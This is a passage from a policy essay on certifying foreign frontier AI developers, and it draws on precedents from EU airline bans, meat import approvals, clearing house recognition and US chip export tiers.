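Requiring both tests nearly eliminates false acceptances but shuts out more than a third of the careful developers. Accepting either test shuts out fewer careful developers but lets in more careless ones. Varying the depth of the check produces the fewest errors here, but only because North's developers are mostly careful. In the four-developer version, where nationality doesn't help predict who is careful, it would average 0.9 errors, compared with 0.8 for giving everyone the ordinary test. It also requires a thorough check that careless companies rarely pass, which AI auditors can't yet offer.

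### Exceptions to an airline ban

The European Union keeps a list of foreign airlines that may not fly there. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2005), the European Commission can ban a single airline or every airline certified in a country. The grounds include serious safety problems at the airline and a home regulator that is unable or unwilling to fix them. The Commission announcement reprinted in Kurzy.cz's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) lists 154 banned airlines, 126 of them banned because regulators in 16 countries supervise airlines inadequately.

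Angola is the only one of those 16 countries with exceptions. The Commission banned all Angolan airlines in 2008, but since 2019 it has exempted the national carrier, TAAG, and a smaller operator, Heli Malongo. An airline can therefore be approved despite its regulator's bad record, as A could be if either test were enough.

Exempted airlines still face checks. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 452/2014* (European Commission, 2014) requires almost every foreign airline that flies commercially to the EU to hold its own authorisation from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). EASA considers the airline's documents, its accident record, inspections of its aircraft at European airports and the quality of its home regulator. It can't authorise an airline if there is evidence of major deficiencies in the regulator's ability to oversee that airline, so both the airline and its regulator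 have to pass.

Under the same regulation, EASA also varies how closely it checks airlines. It normally reviews each one at least every 24 months, but it can shorten that interval if the home regulator seems to be getting worse, or extend it to 48 months if the regulator appears effective and the airline has a clean record.

EASA must limit or suspend an airline's authorisation if it finds a serious breach, such as refusing access to inspectors, or has verifiable evidence that the home regulator can't do its job. It may revoke the authorisation if nobody fixes the problem within 12 months. The Commission considers changes to the ban list at least every three months and must give the airline a chance to be heard. In an emergency, an EU country can ban an airline from its own territory at once.

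A banned airline can ask EASA to audit it, but according to EASA's *FAQ n.19554*, the agency can't authorise the airline until the Commission lifts the ban. A good audit is therefore evidence for an exception but doesn't guarantee one. An AI authority would have to promise more than this to be fair to A.

TAAG's later record shows why exceptions need monitoring. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2476* (2025) reports that an EASA audit in April 2025 found 15 deficiencies that together amounted to a serious breach. EASA began to suspend the airline's authorisation, then stopped in June after accepting the airline's plan to fix the problems. Through the audit, EASA also found that the Angolan regulator's oversight was incomplete and below international standards. An AI authority could similarly learn about a foreign regulator by auditing a developer and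 asking which of the developer's problems the regulator had already found.

Visits to companies can also show whether a regulator does the work its files record. In September 2025, European assessors visited Armenia's aviation authority and two of its airlines. The authority had completed its checklists without checking some key requirements, and it had used an aeroplane checklist to certify a helicopter operator. It later reported resolving 31 of the assessors' 58 observations, but the Commission couldn't confirm this. All Armenian airlines stayed banned, although the assessors had found maintenance satisfactory at both airlines.

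### Approved countries and approved slaughterhouses

The EU's rules on imports of meat and other animal products require approval of both the country and the producer. A slaughterhouse can export to the EU only if the Commission has approved its country for that kind of meat and the slaughterhouse is on a list of approved establishments. The home government proposes the slaughterhouses and vouches for them, and its vets certify each shipment. Commission auditors visit the country periodically to check whether its controls work, and inspectors check shipments at the EU border.

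The EU can withdraw either approval. In 2018 it withdrew approval from 20 Brazilian plants, most of them owned by the food company BRF, after finding problems with Brazil's official controls. Other Brazilian plants continued to export. In 2015 it stopped all imports of Mexican horsemeat because auditors found that the authorities couldn't reliably trace the horses or their drug treatments.

A hygienic slaughterhouse in an unapproved country cannot export to the EU, so it is in the same position as A under a regime finding. The two approvals are also less independent than they appear, because the government that the EU has assessed also chooses the slaughterhouses. If an AI authority let foreign regulators nominate developers for certificates, a regulator that had missed D's carelessness would probably nominate D. Requiring both tests greatly reduces false acceptances only if someone other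 than the home regulator tests the developer.

### Country decisions for clearing houses

A clearing house stands between the two sides of a financial contract and pays one side if the other defaults. If a large one failed, losses could spread through the banking system and, as with a frontier developer, harm people far beyond its customers.

Under the EU law reproduced by EUR-Lex (2025), the Commission first decides whether a foreign country's rules are equivalent to the EU's and whether its authorities enforce them. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) then decides whether to recognise each clearing house, which also requires a cooperation agreement with the home regulator. ESMA reviews each recognition at least every five years and charges fees based on the clearing house's turnover to cover its costs.

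How closely ESMA supervises a foreign clearing house depends on how much damage its failure could do in the EU. For Tier 1 clearing houses, ESMA normally exchanges information with the home regulator once a year. A Tier 2 clearing house is important to the EU's financial stability, so it must itself meet EU requirements under ESMA's supervision. Its home regulator must agree to on-site inspections and exchange information at least monthly. ESMA can accept compliance with comparable home rules, but it keeps its supervisory powers. This approach is useful for AI because a good home regulator doesn't make a frontier model less capable.

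ESMA's published rules on withdrawing recognition cover misconduct by the clearing house, such as making false statements to obtain it. They also cover cases where the home regulator fails to cooperate or the country loses its equivalence decision. ESMA can delay a withdrawal for up to two years to limit disruption.

Several clearing houses have lost recognition because of their governments. In October 2022, ESMA (2022) announced that it would withdraw recognition from six Indian clearing houses because it had no cooperation agreements with their regulators. ESMA had tried to negotiate these agreements, according to its *Decision of AMF/ACPR and BaFin regarding actions relating to their domestic participants* (2023). One of the six, the Clearing Corporation of India, regained recognition on 30 June 2026 after its regulator signed an agreement (ESMA, 2026).

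The Dubai Commodities Clearing Corporation lost its recognition because the Commission had put the United Arab Emirates on a list of countries with weak controls on money laundering. The company asked for two years to adapt instead of three months, but didn't challenge the withdrawal itself. ESMA (2024) reported that an appeal board unanimously dismissed the case. ESMA's reasons in these cases were unrelated to how safely the companies ran their clearing houses.

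### Country tiers and company permits for AI chips

In AI, the closest attempt to combine the two tests concerned access to chips, not to a product market. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that divided the world into three tiers. Buyers in the United States and 18 allies could get advanced chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were in the bottom tier and faced near-certain refusal. The rule limited most other countries to the equivalent of about 50,000 advanced chips each, with an exemption for small orders.

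A company could apply for an authorisation to get more chips than its location would normally allow. A company based in the top tier (the United States and the 18 allies) needed only one authorisation to build data centres in most of the world. It had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in the top tier and no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. A company based in the middle tier needed a separate authorisation for each country, which could eventually allow it about 320,000 chips there. Authorised companies had to meet security standards and report to the US Commerce Department. Companies based in the bottom tier could not apply.

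The rule combined a judgement about countries with one about companies, and some of its limits applied to a company's worldwide operations. But its security checks tested whether a company was likely to let chips or model weights reach the wrong people, not whether its models were safe to sell. The United States could also make demands because American companies designed the chips other countries wanted, whereas a country that certifies foreign models can offer only access to its customers.

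On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It objected to the burden on companies and to the diplomatic damage from placing dozens of countries in a second tier, including 17 EU members whose ten fellow members were in the top tier. The framework therefore provides no evidence of how well such a system works.

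The rescission left in place older controls that require licences to export the most advanced chips to China and several dozen other countries. An approval scheme from 2024 lets vetted data centres in some of those countries receive chips without a licence for each shipment. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering some sales to China case by case, including Nvidia's H200 chip. A newer rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). As of late 2026, US controls therefore depend on where chips are and who uses them, but there is no general system of country tiers.

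### A possible design for AI

An AI authority could borrow parts of these systems. The design below is an illustration, and its time limits and sampling rates are invented.

| | Developer in a recognised country | Developer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Presumed safe | Default treatment until certified |
| Main evidence | The home regulator's audit reports | An audit by a team the authority appoints |
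| New models | Automated tests | Automated tests and expert review |
| Sample checks | A limited audit every year for frontier developers, and for one in five of the others | At least one unannounced check a year |
| Expiry | Two years, with the regime finding | One year |

The regime finding would be rebuttable, so evidence about a developer could overturn the presumption that it is safe. If D's model failed the automated tests, or D hid an incident, the authority could suspend D without finding fault with North's regulator. D would then have to qualify by the direct route.

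The direct route would let A qualify without waiting for South to reform. The authority would still need a narrow finding that South's government permits inspections and can't secretly order A to remove safeguards. A might also have to post a deposit and report incidents directly to the authority.

Frontier developers need an annual audit because random sampling works badly when there are so few of them. If the authority audited one developer in five each year and an audit caught careless ones 80 per cent of the time, it would have only a 16 per cent chance of catching D in any year and would take more than six years on average to do so. With an annual audit, it would have an 80 per cent chance of catching D in the first year. D would then probably be falsely accepted for only a short time, although a single year could be long enough for a disaster.

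Both groups would have company-wide duties for harms that cross borders, such as protecting their model weights everywhere and reporting serious incidents wherever they happened. The reporting duty has a precedent in the EU's airline rules, which require a foreign airline to report even accidents involving aircraft it never intends to fly to Europe.

The rules for withdrawal should separate a developer's failings from its government's:

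- A developer would lose its presumption or certificate if it misled auditors, refused access it was free to give, or released a substantially changed model without telling the authority.
- A government that blocked inspections would cost its developers any certificates that depended on them.
- The regime finding would end early if the home regulator stopped sharing its reports, or if sample checks found two serious problems in a year that it had missed.

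If a regime finding ended, careful developers such as C would have six months to qualify by the direct route. During that time they could keep selling their existing models, subject to urgent safety orders. A similar grace period would have helped the clearing houses that lost recognition because of their governments. For open-weight models, the authority would have to finish its checks before release.

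### Complexity

The authority would need two kinds of scarce staff, some to assess regulators and others to audit developers. A sensible authority would start with direct certificates and add regime findings only where a country had many developers, or where secrecy made relying on the home regulator worthwhile. Even then, relying on the home regulator would save less than mutual recognition does for drug inspections, because frontier developers would still face an annual audit.

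Developers would also try to choose the easier route. A company in South could register its headquarters in North while keeping its engineers and computers at home. In aviation, European officials already treat it as one sign of weak oversight when an airline's certificate comes from a country other than the one where it mainly does business. An AI authority could ignore the registered address and ask which regulator can enter the offices where a developer trains its models.

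### Political discretion

A combined system gives politicians more decisions to influence, including which countries to recognise, which companies to exempt and when approvals expire. For example, when Britain left the EU, it copied the EU's rules on clearing houses into its own law, and the European Commission accepted that the two systems were equivalent. Even so, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/215* (2025) expires on 30 June 2028, and the Commission can revoke it at any time.

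According to the decision, a single British clearing house handles over 90 per cent of euro interest-rate derivatives cleared outside exchanges. The EU wants its banks to depend less on that company, and the three-year limit gives new rules time to move some of the business to the EU. Reducing that dependence could make a crisis easier to manage, but it would also benefit European competitors. In December 2025, ESMA reviewed two British clearing houses and kept their recognition, but only until the same 2028 date (ESMA 2025), since a clearing house can't keep its access after the decision about its country expires, even if it has followed the rules.

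Wang (2026), in *The role of the European Union equivalence regime in global capital markets*, argues that the EU uses equivalence decisions both to protect financial stability and to project its regulatory power. Governments would be at least as tempted to use AI equivalence decisions to project power, since they see AI as a strategic industry. Published criteria, written reasons and a right to be heard would make abuse easier to spot. Letting developers apply for certification individually would also help, provided that officials had to certify any developer that met the criteria.

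### Less pressure on governments

Angola seems to support the worry that exempting a country's best companies reduces the pressure on its government. Its national airline has been exempt since 2019, yet the 2025 audit found poor oversight, and the regulator twice failed to send information the Commission had requested about airline supervision. The Commission was still consulting Angola in June 2026, according to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1317* (2026).

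Kyrgyzstan had no exemptions and did reform its aviation oversight. It adopted a new aviation law, doubled its regulator's staff in several fields and put every airline through certification again. The Times of Central Asia reported that the country had also reduced the number of active operators and that European assessors still found weaknesses. The Commission lifted the ban in June 2026, nearly 20 years after imposing it.

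The European Commission (2009) reviewed its own ban list and called it a strong incentive for airlines and regulators to improve, but the results are less impressive than that suggests. Of the 16 countries whose regulators were still failing in June 2026, 15 had no exempted airlines, so even banning all their airlines had not made those governments fix their oversight. Small countries with few flights to Europe may have little to gain from fixing it.

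An authority could keep some pressure on South by giving recognised countries advantages that A's certificate doesn't provide, such as approvals that last longer and fewer repeated audits. South's government would then have something to offer A in return for A's support for domestic rules. The advantages would have to be large enough to matter to A, but if they were too large, A would again be at a serious disadvantage because of its government's failings.
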